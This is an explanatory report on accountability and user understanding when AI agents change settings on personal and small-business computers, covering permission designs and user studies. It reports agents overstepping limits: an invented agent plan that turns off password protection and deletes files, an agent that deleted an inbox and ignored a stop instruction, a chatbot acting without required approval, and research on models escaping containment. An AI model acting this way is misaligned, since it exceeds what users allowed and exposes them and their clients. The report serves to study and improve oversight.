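# Accountability and user understanding when AI agents change settings on personal and small-business computers

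## What agents can change on a computer, and who is involved

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer. If a user says the speakers are silent, a chatbot lists things to try, while an agent can unmute them. Since 2025, agents have reached people with no training in computing. Some come with new Windows laptops, some come with a chat subscription, and a few are free programs that anyone can download and run at home. The vendor is the company that supplies the agent to the user. It may have made the underlying model or may rent it from another company.

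Agents move and delete files, install programs and change settings. In a large company, an IT department decides which agents may run and deals with the consequences. Most households and small firms have nobody in that role, so the person who asks the agent for help must also judge its plan (its statement, before it acts, of the changes it intends to make), approve the changes, notice when something has gone wrong and work out whom to ask. How hard this is depends first on how much of the computer the agent can reach.

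### Agents inside the settings app

The narrowest kind of agent is built into the operating system's settings app. Microsoft's *Introducing a new generation of Windows experiences* (2025) announced one for Windows 11 and gave "my mouse pointer is too small" as an example of what a user might type. Microsoft released it that July, and the company's *Windows 11 is the home for AI on the PC* (2025) says it covers hundreds of settings. Microsoft's *Become your very own tech "pro" with Agent in Settings* (2025) promotes it for ordinary household tasks such as changing wallpaper, adjusting audio levels and connecting a new printer.

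According to Microsoft's technical documentation, the user first describes the change they want in ordinary words in the search box. A small language model called Settings Mu, which runs on the laptop itself, tries to match the description to an existing setting in the app. If it finds no confident match, the user gets ordinary search results. If it finds one, the agent suggests the setting and changes it only when the user explicitly asks. The user can then undo the change. Because the agent can only choose from existing settings, the damage from a misunderstanding is limited to one wrong choice.

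Agents can misunderstand requests. In Windows Central's *Windows 11 adds an AI agent to help you manage settings*, a tester muted a PC and typed "I can't hear sound coming from the speakers"; the agent showed the standard sound settings and did not offer to unmute. It did not help with a complaint that the screen was "TO dark" until the tester corrected the spelling. It then raised the brightness without stating by how much. The undo option appeared only for some settings, and only if the tester stayed in the search box. This was one person using a pre-release version, so the test doesn't indicate how often the agent errs today. It does show that even a one-click change can leave the user unsure what changed, and that the option to undo it may soon disappear.

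The agent needs a Copilot+ PC, Microsoft's label for Windows machines with a chip suited to running AI models. The agent worked only in English when it was released in July 2025. The annual Windows update of autumn 2026 includes it. Miranda (2026), in *Microsoft prometió un Windows 11 con menos IA*, relays a report that administrators can remove the agent only from the Enterprise, IoT Enterprise and Education editions. Most consumer machines run Home or Pro, so households and small firms can ignore the agent but cannot remove it. This is more annoying than dangerous because the agent waits for a click.

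Microsoft is also testing commands in the taskbar's search box. *Windows 11 testa comandos pela busca e Copilot poderá organizar arquivos* (Batista, 2026) reports that since 7 October 2026 some members of the Windows Insider programme (volunteers who try unfinished versions) have been able to use the box to switch on Bluetooth or dark mode, adjust brightness and mute the sound.

Siri on Macs and iPhones and Gemini on Android phones can change a few simple settings on request, and Google Assistant brought similar voice commands to Chromebooks. Phones isolate apps from one another, so an agent from an outside vendor can change far less on a phone than on a Windows PC or a Mac.

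### Agents that work across the whole desktop

A general desktop agent is not limited to a fixed list of settings. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) introduced Copilot Actions to Windows Insiders outside the European Economic Area that November. The user describes a task, and the agent tries to complete it on a separate desktop, operating desktop and web applications much as a person would. Microsoft called it experimental, warned that it could make mistakes and asked testers to watch its work closely. *Microsoft brings agentic AI to Windows 11 with Copilot Actions*, from the how-to site Pureinfotech, says the agent can adjust settings, clean out temporary files and handle the user's own files, and that it is off until the user turns it on.

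A year later Microsoft was preparing to give the main Copilot app such powers. In its October 2026 announcement, *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, the company promised that Copilot would act on the PC with the user's permission. Nová reports in *Copilot toho zvládne víc, poradí si i s místními soubory* that this includes moving files and changing system settings, and that it will be available on Copilot+ PCs within months. Jacob Andreou, the vice-president in charge of Copilot, told the press that it would be able to control and change whatever he can as a user, but always with permission.

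Microsoft demonstrated the file-handling part at its Ignite conference in November, as TecStudio's *Copilot do Windows 11 vai organizar arquivos locais após autorização do usuário* (2026) describes. Copilot was asked to find analysts' reports in the Downloads folder and put them in a OneDrive folder for sharing. It requested access for that session only, then created a folder and moved eight PDFs into it one at a time, showing a list on the screen and an undo button at the end. None of the file names identified the file as an analyst's report, and Copilot had read the contents to decide which ones qualified. To check that decision, a user would have had to open the files too, including those left in Downloads.

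Two products share the name Cowork. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, on general release since June 2026, does whole office tasks; *Microsoft Introducing new Unified Copilot Desktop App with Home, Code, and Autopilot* gives a customer briefing and a financial close package as examples. A Windows tutorial from October 2026, *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app*, covers a switch that lets Copilot Cowork act automatically on the user's behalf. Anthropic's Claude Cowork works on Macs and Windows PCs and can create, edit and delete files in folders the user gives it access to. Another Microsoft agent, Autopilot, keeps working in the background when the user is away, and was still in private testing in October 2026.

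### Coding agents and open-source agents at home

Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can change the most, because they can run commands directly on the operating system. Their makers designed them for writing software, but their commands can also reinstall a printer or erase a disk. A command can change anything the user's account has permission to change, including settings that have no visible button in Windows.

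OpenClaw gives this power to anyone who installs it. The free program, created by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, runs on the user's own machine and takes orders through WhatsApp and other chat services. It can read email, manage calendars and run commands. According to Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, it had more than 260,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub by March 2026, though stars measure interest rather than use. Users extend it with add-ons called skills. By February of that year, reviewers of one skill marketplace had found 341 malicious entries, which had compromised more than 9,000 installations. Nobody knows how many of these installations belong to people who could read a command before it ran.

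### A worked example: the office printer

The following case is invented. A bookkeeping firm of five people has one office printer, which also scans documents to a folder on the owner's laptop. The owner keeps clients' accounts and family photos on this laptop and takes it home in the evening. One morning the printer stops responding. The owner asks a general desktop agent to make the printer work from the laptop again, and the agent proposes five changes.

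| Change | Effect on the laptop | Relation to the request |
|---|---|---|
| A. Remove the printer from Windows and add it again | Replaces a broken connection with a fresh one | Serves the task |
| B. Switch the office Wi-Fi from public to private | Windows trusts the network and lets other devices on it find the laptop | Serves the task |
| C. Turn on file and printer sharing | Other devices can reach the folders and printers that the laptop shares | Serves the task, because the scans arrive in a shared folder |
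| D. Turn off password-protected sharing | Other devices can open shared folders without an account or password on the laptop | Overreach |
| E. Delete 40 GB of old downloads | Frees disk space and removes whatever the files contained | Overreach |

Overreach is an action that goes beyond what the user asked for, whether or not it does harm. E is the clearer case because the owner had not mentioned the disk, and printing needs far less than 40 GB of free space. Deleting the downloads was overreach even if they were worthless and their loss harmed nobody.

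Change D is harder to spot because it is partly related to the task. The printer needs access to the scan folder, which the owner could provide by entering a user name and password on the printer once. Change D avoids this step by removing the login check for every device on the network. Both methods would make the scanner work, so an agent that aims only at a working scanner has no reason to choose the more careful one.

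### Why a changed setting differs from a wrong answer

A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until someone acts on it. That person has to find the right menu and change the setting, and may reconsider at either step. People do follow bad instructions without understanding them, so the difference between a chatbot and an agent is partly one of degree. But an agent gives the user less time to reconsider, and when a plan contains several changes, the user may approve them all with a single click.

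Password-protected sharing stays off after the owner has closed the conversation, restarted the laptop and forgotten about the session. Nothing on the screen looks different. Anyone would notice a screen that was suddenly too bright, but here the owner is likely to check only whether the printer works, which it does with or without D.

D would also do little on its own, because with sharing off, other devices have no folder to open. The weakness comes from combining D with B and C, both of which are sensible, so somebody who looked at the five changes one at a time could easily miss it. Windows also groups password-protected sharing under the heading "All networks", although it applies the choice between public and private to one network at a time. If the owner's home Wi-Fi is also set to private, a guest there can open the clients' scans.

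Harm may come much later, or never. Three weeks after the change, a visiting client might ask for the office Wi-Fi password and then come across the scan folder, which contains other clients' papers. By then the owner has no particular reason to think of the printer. Many of the changes agents make carry no such risk, and a user can quickly restore a display setting. But a non-expert cannot tell risky changes from harmless ones by looking at the computer.

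### The parties

When something like this comes to light, quite a number of people and companies turn out to have had a hand in it:

- The user asks for the task and answers the agent's questions.
- The owner or administrator of the machine decides which programs and accounts it has. In the printer example one person is user, owner and administrator at once. Had an employee typed the request on a computer belonging to the firm, these would be different people, and the employee might have had no authority to agree to change D.
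- The vendor supplies the agent, chooses what it can reach by default and words its questions and warnings.
- The model developer trains the model that the agent runs on. For the agent in Settings, Microsoft is both vendor and model developer. OpenClaw's users usually connect it to another company's model, and since Steinberger left for OpenAI an open-source foundation has looked after the program, so there may be no vendor in the usual sense.
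- The operating-system maker designs the settings themselves and the routes by which agents get to them. Windows now has connectors through which agents can reach files and settings. Miranda reports that an agent needs explicit permission to touch files through the File Explorer connector, but that only the Enterprise, IoT Enterprise and Education editions let an administrator switch the connectors off altogether.
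- Makers of add-on tools extend what an agent can do, as the authors of OpenClaw's skills do. The user may never have heard of them.
- The IT provider is the outside firm or person that looks after a household's or small business's computers. It often gets the first telephone call, about a change it neither made nor saw.

### Cause, explanation and payment

"Who is responsible?" runs together three questions, and they can have different answers.

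One question is who caused the change. The agent switched off the password check, following a plan the model produced, and the owner agreed to it. An add-on or a web page that the agent consulted may have suggested the shortcut. Evidence can settle part of this if the computer distinguishes the agent's actions from the owner's. Microsoft treats that as a task for the operating system. *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence* lists identity, meaning a clear indication of which agent acted, as one part of Microsoft's security model, alongside containment and central management. The announcement is aimed at organisations with IT staff, which a five-person firm does not have.

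Another question is who should be able to explain what the change does and why the agent made it. The owner approved D but quite possibly can explain neither. A competent IT provider can explain what password-protected sharing is, but can only guess why the agent turned it off. The vendor is better placed than either because it designed the agent and decided what records it keeps, although even good records may not fully explain a model's choice. Li describes an incident in which OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory who works on AI safety, and observes that reconstructing what the agent did and why was not straightforward.

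Law, contract and insurance determine who must pay, and the answer need not follow from the answers to the other two questions. An insurer may pay for a loss it did not cause, and a vendor whose agent made the change may have limited its liability in its terms of use. Li treats it as a settled starting principle that an agent is not a legal person in any jurisdiction and that its acts count as those of its owner. Under that principle, the bookkeeping firm would be answerable to its clients for the exposed papers, but the principle does not settle whether the firm could then recover the money from the vendor.

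## Setting limits before the agent starts

An owner can prevent some of this damage before giving the agent a task, but telling the agent to be careful is a weak safeguard. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, notes that the safety researcher whose email OpenClaw deleted had told it to ask for confirmation before acting. OpenClaw continued even when she told it to stop. An instruction in the chat works only if the model follows it. A limit in the stricter sense is one that the operating system, or another program outside the agent, enforces regardless of what the model does.

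### Sorting changes by four tests

To set limits, the owner first has to know which changes deserve them. Four questions are enough for most changes:

1. Consequence: what does the owner lose if the change turns out to be wrong?
2. Reversibility: could the owner put things back a month later, without the agent's help?
3. Reach: does the change affect one program, the whole machine, the network or other people?
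4. Privilege: can an ordinary account make the change, or does it take administrator rights?

If the loss is small, the owner can undo it and the effect stays within one program or device, the owner can allow the change. A change that destroys something for good, or strips protection from other people's data, belongs under "never" if the agent can finish the task without it. Everything else goes under "ask", at least to begin with. For the office printer, the sorting comes out like this:

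| Change | Consequence if wrong | Reversibility | Reach | Privilege | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Remove the printer and add it again | No printing until someone adds it | Easy | One device | Ordinary account, if the driver is already on the laptop | Allow |
| B. Switch the office Wi-Fi to private | Other devices can find the laptop | One switch | The laptop, on that network | Usually administrator | Ask |
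| C. Turn on file and printer sharing | Other devices can reach shared folders | One switch | The network | Administrator | Ask |
| D. Turn off password-protected sharing | Strangers on the network can open clients' scans | One switch, but copied scans stay copied | The network and the firm's clients | Administrator | Never |
| E. Delete 40 GB of old downloads | Unknown until somebody misses a file | Doubtful without a backup | One folder, perhaps with clients' papers in it | Ordinary account | Never |

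The second test has to cover whatever can happen while the setting is wrong. D looks harmless on this test if the owner thinks only of the switch, but nobody can take back a scan that a visitor has copied.

E needs no special rights, although it could do the most lasting damage of the five, so the privilege a change requires is a poor guide to the harm it could do. Privilege is still useful to know because it shows which changes the computer can block by itself. "Never" also does not have to be permanent, since the owner can clear out the downloads another day, after looking through them.

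### What accounts, workspaces and folder permissions stop

Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the rights its task needs. There are four main ways to apply it to an agent on a personal computer.

The oldest limit is to run the agent from a standard account instead of an administrator account. A standard account can run programs and change its own files, but Windows requires an administrator's password for changes that affect the whole machine. This stops D, unless somebody types the password. It doesn't stop E, because the downloads belong to the account's own user. Many small-business owners also work from an administrator account all day, because the first account Windows creates on a new PC is an administrator account.

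A separate account limits the agent further by giving it its own login. The user's personal folders are closed to the agent until the user shares them, much as they would be to a colleague with a login on the same PC. The computer can also distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, which matters for the record of what happened.

A contained workspace separates the agent from the user while both are working. According to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), running an agent in its own Windows session keeps it away from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices. For example, the agent cannot type into a banking window that the user has left open.

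Folder permission then determines which files the agent can open. It is the only one of the four that could have protected the downloads, and only if the agent had no access to that folder.

All four work from outside the agent. Microsoft's October 2026 announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the reason: "An agent cannot be its own security authority." Its example is a coding agent that, while updating a website, changes the production server's configuration because that is the fastest way to finish. Change D is the same kind of shortcut in a smaller office.

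### Windows as it stood in late 2026

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes how Windows 11 combines these limits, starting with Copilot Actions, and Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) explains the setting that turns them on. The setting is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. It then applies to everyone who uses the computer, so a parent who tries it also enables it for the children's accounts. Windows creates a standard account for the agent and a workspace where it can keep working while the user does something else. Because the agent has its own account, testers who tried to shut down the PC during a Copilot Actions conversation could get a surprising warning that someone else was still using it.

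The agent can request access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, turning on the setting gave the agent read and write access to all six, and the user could revoke that access only by turning the whole feature off. Later preview builds added a page for each agent with three options, "Allow always", "Ask every time" and "Never allow".

These options are coarse. Each covers the six folders as a group, and permission to read comes with permission to write. An owner who lets an agent read one PDF in Downloads also lets it change the clients' accounts in Documents. Even under "Never allow", an agent account can open any folder that is open to every account on the machine, which may include the scan folder. Microsoft says in its own principles that agents' privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound", and it has promised finer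 controls before general release.

In June 2026 the support page still described the setting as a preview. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that another part of the design, Microsoft Execution Containers, became generally available in October. Developers use this toolkit to confine an agent or the code it generates. It can block a single process from files and network addresses outside a set list, or give the agent a session with its own account. When Microsoft introduced the toolkit in June, it said the first release would support only sessions without an interactive desktop, which would not suit an agent that repairs a printer by clicking through dialog boxes.

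Developers and IT administrators write the rules for these containers. A household has neither, so whether an agent is confined at home depends mostly on its vendor. OpenClaw's Windows version and GitHub's command-line coding agent already use the toolkit. But Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* also describes a setup in which the agent itself runs in the user's own session and only its commands and calls to other programs can run in containers. Before installing an agent, an owner should ask the vendor which account it runs under and which folders it can write to.

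### When the task needs administrator rights

Change C needs administrator rights, and B usually does, so an agent with a standard account cannot finish the owner's repair. Windows can block the change or prompt an administrator to approve it. If the owner approves a command window with administrator rights so that the agent can turn on file sharing, the agent can also run the command for D in the same window, and neither the separate account nor the folder permissions will stop it.

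Microsoft's rule that an agent must never hold more rights than the user who started it is little help here, because that user is an administrator. It would be safer for the agent to name the two switches and for the owner or IT provider to flip them by hand. This takes a few minutes and gives up some of the agent's convenience.

An agent account works best against actions the task doesn't require, and offers very little protection against misuse of the rights it does require. The containment is also imperfect. Microsoft points to research in which models are developing the ability to escape it, and plans a stronger form based on small virtual machines for riskier work.

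### An experiment with standing rules

Standing rules, such as "Allow always" and "Never allow", are choices made in advance that cover a whole kind of action. They are meant to reduce interruptions and let users decide calmly, before the agent is halfway through a job. In August 2026 Yan tested whether people without a software background get those benefits.

Yan analysed results from 113 American adults recruited through an online research panel, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of sorting email, getting to the airport and tidying up travel plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport, buying $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading bank transactions,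 reading private messages and posting publicly about the trip.

Everybody saw the same plain descriptions of the actions, but the permission design differed:

- With approval of every action, 34 people allowed or refused all 18.
- With automated review, a model checked each action first. It let eight run and sent ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions. This group had 44 people.
- With standing rules, 35 people first chose allow, ask or never for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five required actions outside these categories ran automatically.

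| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setup |

After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the required actions went ahead under every design. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time over a single day.

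The rules people chose explain most of this. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreach actions in total. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the actions they covered, and the "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 triggered "ask" prompts, and people approved 133 of them. So of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when prompted.

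The breadth of the categories can explain only part of why people chose "ask" so often. Three of the four categories contained both wanted and unwanted actions. A flat "never" on spending would have stopped the airport ride along with the lounge pass, and "never" rules did block 11 required actions in the study. But 23 of the 35 people also chose "ask" for private information, where "never" would not have blocked anything they wanted, because every such action that day was overreach. They had no way of knowing that in advance.

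The high approval rate under standing rules is harder to explain. People approved 67% of the overreach actions that reached them as prompts, compared with 40% when every action needed their approval and 46% with automated review. Part of that gap may come from selection, because people who firmly objected to a category could choose "never", which removed their refusals from the count of prompts. Selection does not explain why the overall blocking rate was lower under standing rules, since that rate includes automatic blocks. The gap also remains when the call to the airport, which almost everyone approved and many would think helpful, is excluded, with approval rates of 61% under standing rules and 32% when every action needed approval.

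The experiment compared three designs that differed in when people decided, how broad each decision was and how many prompts followed, so Yan cannot say which of these caused the gap between groups. Finer categories might have produced fewer "ask" rules. The money and messages were imaginary, and people may guard their own bank records more closely. Yan assigned some later participants only to the standing-rules group, which weakens the randomisation, but the gap was slightly larger among participants recruited before this change.

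Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, with no reliable difference between them. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" to a similar example minutes earlier, before the task, was then prompted to approve the overreach action. Participants approved it in 24 of those cases. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, but a limit that the agent can get past by asking is of little use to someone who wanted one.

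### How reliably software can sort actions into plain categories

A rule such as "never delete" can work outside an experiment only if something identifies which of an agent's tools delete things. Tools are the operations that other programs offer to an agent, often under technical names. In the experiment, Yan had fixed the category of every action beforehand. Yan also built a separate prototype in which a language model read each tool's name, description and expected inputs and sorted the tool by consequence. Yan compared the model's answers with labels from three people.

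The model picked the right main action for 90% of 100 tools it had not seen before, but produced the complete set of correct labels for only 69%. The test deliberately included ambiguous and risky tools, so everyday performance may be better. When Yan repeated the sorting ten times, the clear cases were sorted the same way each time, but the action labels for five of ten difficult tools varied between runs.

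With a simulated "never" rule, the prototype failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending doubtful cases to the user cut failures to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Yan concludes that the sorting is too unreliable to be a security boundary on its own. Yan did not test it against tools with deliberately misleading descriptions.

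Computer repair raises a further difficulty because the prototype classifies a tool by what it can do in general, regardless of what the agent is doing with it at that moment. A coding agent may make all five printer changes through one tool that runs commands, so re-adding the printer and deleting the downloads would fall into the same category. Yan's four categories cover spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, so they also leave out D, turning off a password check. In the experiment, an action outside the categories ran without a prompt, whereas the prototype would have prompted the user. A household that copies the four categories should add a fifth for security settings.

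### What permission systems offer now

Yan's designs resemble what is on the market. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. None of the proposals had all three qualities they looked for: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that does not depend on an AI model's judgement. Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which most of the commercial agents handled better.

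The commercial agents tended either to prompt constantly or to hand decisions to a model that users could barely see or control. Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" and found that the chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. OpenAI's Codex was more transparent because its automated review was off by default and had a visible switch, although the switch covered every tool in the session. ChatGPT's agent mode used a remote browser and offered no permission settings for it.

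Once Claude Cowork users had granted access to a folder, or permission to delete files in it, they could not withdraw it within the app. This matters more on a computer full of clients' papers. A new session started without the permission, but an old one stayed in the history and kept it. The only ways Michael and Roesner found to end it permanently were to use the operating system's controls, where available, or to uninstall the app.

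Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* says that Copilot Cowork is open to personal accounts. Cowork sorts actions by consequence, much as the four tests do. The tutorial *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app* lists actions for which Cowork always asks the user or hands over control, whatever the setting for automatic actions. They include payments, sending personal details to websites, messaging other people, deleting files and making security-related changes. The list is sensible, but its rule for every item is "ask", and most of the overreach in the standing-rules group of Yan's experiment went ahead under that rule.

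Vendors can block some actions entirely. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Understand Cowork guardrails and limitations* stated that Cowork could not open files on the user's own device or delete anything in OneDrive or SharePoint. By October, the tutorial listed file deletion among the actions that need approval. The two pages may describe different ways of reaching a file. Still, an update can change a blocked action into one that only needs approval, so an owner who relies on a vendor's block should recheck it from time to time.

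### What to settle in advance

The best candidates for "never" are actions that cause little trouble if refused but could do serious damage if done by mistake. On a repair job these include permanent deletion, spending money, opening folders that the repair doesn't need, and turning off a password, firewall, virus scanner or backup. If "never" blocks a useful step, the owner will probably notice the unfinished job and can do that step by hand, whereas a harmful action approved under "ask" may go unnoticed for weeks. Adjusting sound or brightness and re-adding a printer are less risky and can go under "allow", which also saves the owner's attention for the remaining prompts.

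The owner should set these rules in the computer's own controls wherever possible. Repairing a printer requires none of the six folders, so the owner can choose "Never allow", which would prevent E if the agent runs in the Windows workspace. That setting does not restrict an agent that runs in the owner's own account. In that case, the owner can create a standard account by hand, share only what the job needs and run the agent there.

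"Ask" postpones a decision, so it limits the agent only if the person refuses when prompted. The owner can reduce the number of prompts by making the rules narrower. B could become "private on the office Wi-Fi, never on any other network", and C could cover only the scan folder. Yan suggests that agents could propose such rules when a user repeatedly gives the same answer, with the user confirming each one. Yan also cites tests with simulated users in which a rule that suited one case did not always suit the next, so narrow rules also need occasional review.

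The agent will still have to ask before making some changes, such as replacing the printer's driver. The owner can decide beforehand when to refuse, for instance if the driver comes from anywhere but the manufacturer's site. When the job is over, the owner should withdraw the agent's folder access and delete the old session if the app stores permissions in it.

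## Writing a plan the user can understand

Under "ask", the owner decides, and can do so well only if the agent explains each change in terms a non-expert can judge. Software developers already draft plans with their agents before work starts, which *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) treats as a form of oversight. Developers can check such a plan against the code, but a bookkeeper has nothing comparable, so the plan has to contain all the information needed to decide.

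### What a plan should contain

For each change, the agent should give:

- the setting's name as it appears on the user's screen
- its present value and the proposed one
- why the task needs the change
- what the user will notice afterwards, even if that is nothing
- what could go wrong, and for whom
- how to undo it without the agent's help

The agent should also list, once for the whole job, what it will leave alone. Without the present value, nobody can restore the setting later. "For whom" matters because the user is not always the person at risk. Change D endangers the firm's clients, who never see the plan.

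### The printer plan, written twice

Suppose the owner has not yet put D and E under "never", so the agent is free to propose all five changes. It might write:

1. Delete the print queue and recreate it on a new TCP/IP port.
2. Set NetworkCategory to Private on the active connection profile.
3. Enable the File and Printer Sharing firewall rule group.
4. Enable the Guest account and set EveryoneIncludesAnonymous to 1.
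5. Purge stale items from the Downloads directory (40 GB).

Each line is accurate, but the fourth turns off password-protected sharing without using the word "password", and the fifth sounds like routine maintenance. The owner can probably tell that the list concerns the printer and the network, and may well approve it for that reason.

The same five changes fit into fewer than 200 words that the owner can judge:

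> Two of the changes aren't needed for printing or scanning. Turning off password-protected sharing (D) would let anyone on the Wi-Fi here, and perhaps at home, open your clients' scans. Instead, you can enter a user name and password on the printer once. If you do turn the protection off, you can turn it back on later, but copied scans stay copied. Deleting 40 GB of old downloads (E) may remove clients' papers, which you could recover only from a backup, and printing doesn't need the space. The other three changes are needed. Turning on file and printer sharing (C) lets scans reach this laptop, but anyone with a password for the laptop could open its shared folders. Changing the office Wi-Fi from public to private (B) lets the printer find the laptop, but other devices here can find it too. Removing the office printer and adding it again (A) replaces the broken connection, but you may have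 to choose your paper settings again. You can undo B, C and D under Settings > Network & internet, and if A fails, you can add the printer under Bluetooth & devices. Printing and scanning will work again, and nothing else will look different. Your antivirus, other programs, documents and photos will be left alone.

The firewall is missing from the last line because turning on file sharing changes its rules.

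D and E stand out here only because the agent sorted them correctly. A model could just as easily write that D is needed "so that scans can reach the laptop", which sounds plausible but is wrong. One safeguard is to make the agent state what happens if the owner refuses each change. Refusing C would stop scans from reaching the laptop, refusing D would mean typing a password into the printer once, and refusing E would have no effect. The model may get these answers wrong too, but the owner can check them, for example by refusing D and trying the scanner.

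### Order, grouping and detail

The rewritten plan starts with the riskiest changes because many people won't read to the end. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans their coding agents write. Six skimmed the plans, limited the time they spent on them or skipped them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the change or expected to inspect the result. The bookkeeper won't get a later chance to catch a problem with D, because nothing on the screen will look different.

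Another choice is whether to describe the agent's steps or their results. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked twelve employees of a large technology firm to check answers that a web-browsing agent had produced, using three kinds of summary. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. People who missed an error often said that the steps had looked reasonable. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, which may account for part of the gap.

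The result suggests that a plan should state what the changes achieve and what the agent has assumed. In the printer plan, for example, the agent should state its assumption that the laptop shares only the scans folder, because if that is wrong, C exposes more than the owner expects. Some participants found the list of requirements hard to follow because it was separate from the steps, so an agent should still number its steps when one depends on another.

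Listing the changes separately lets the owner refuse D and keep C. Grouping them can show their combined effect, which matters here because D opens the scan folder only when combined with B and C. A plan can do both by giving each choice its own line and adding a sentence on what the changes do together. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) gives some support for a structured layout. It found that participants who saw an agent's finished work as a workflow recalled more of its major steps than those who saw it as a chat.

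A plan can hide commands and driver versions, which only a technician needs, behind a "Show details" button. Felder and colleagues took this approach in a plan-review tool for programmers, also called WAYPOINT. It keeps the scope, exclusions and main decisions visible and collapses the instructions meant for the agent. Each assumption comes with evidence, a planned check or the consequence if it is false.

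Folding can also hide mistakes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the low-level values. If the visible line is "share the scan folder" but the folded command shares all of Documents, the owner will approve the command without knowing what it shares. Folder names, amounts deleted and the people who gain access should therefore stay visible. Ideally, the software copies these details from the command so that the model cannot paraphrase them wrongly.

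### What newcomers make of an agent

A plan also has to make up for what its reader doesn't know about agents. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people who were new to agents, though most of them used chatbots often. Each person attempted two of three tasks: planning a holiday, making slides, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. They used Operator (from OpenAI) or Manus, two commercial agents that can control a web browser, and thought aloud as they worked.

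Most participants completed the tasks reasonably well and liked the agents, but many were unsure what the agent could do, how much they had to spell out and what they had to do themselves. When Operator asked people to "Take Over" to sign in to Google Slides, some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves. One complained, "you're throwing the job back at me".

Fourteen of the 31 users ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking bots. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users did not notice the failure or blamed their own computer. The agents' running logs were little help because key steps were hard to spot in the dense, uniform text.

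These findings suggest that the plan for the printer should say that the owner enters the password on the printer and the agent does the rest, and that it should end with a test page and a test scan so that the owner can recognise a failure. Shome and colleagues recommend letting users review and edit a plan before the agent starts, but they did not test this. Their participants were American and relatively young, and people who rarely use AI may be more puzzled than they were.

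*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) lists 21 topics that designers of such agents should consider. To develop the list, the researchers reviewed eleven agents and interviewed eight practitioners at a large technology company. Then 20 users booked holiday rentals or shopped online through an "agent" that a researcher was secretly playing. Four of the topics concern the user's mental model of the agent: what it can do, how it and the user interact with the screen, which programs and data it can reach, and what risks it brings.

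Liang and colleagues found no missing topics in their sessions with users, which is some evidence that the list is complete, but they did not measure how accurate users' ideas were. The list is still useful for checking a plan. The printer plan covers risks fairly well but omits what the agent can't do, such as repair a faulty cable.

### Trust in plans that look right

Letting users correct the plan seems like an obvious remedy. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested it with 248 people and a simulated assistant built on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. Each participant did six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, booking a flight and setting an alarm. The assistant's initial plan was correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plans, supervise each step as the assistant carried it out, do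 both or do neither.

Among people who could not edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed one. Someone who trusted all six original plans would have been right half the time. Every group averaged 50% or 51%, so editing did not improve people's accuracy.

Editing helped a few people fix a flawed plan for two currency trades. The model had put both trades into one step, so the assistant carried out only one. Nobody who had to accept that plan got the right result, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. But editing also made good plans worse. The average quality of the three correct plans fell from a perfect 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8, and more people ended up with the wrong alarm. Taking part in planning also raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

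Supervising the assistant's steps helped most in a task about a trip to Japan, where it raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%. The plan for that task was sound, and the assistant went wrong only when it chose an itinerary.

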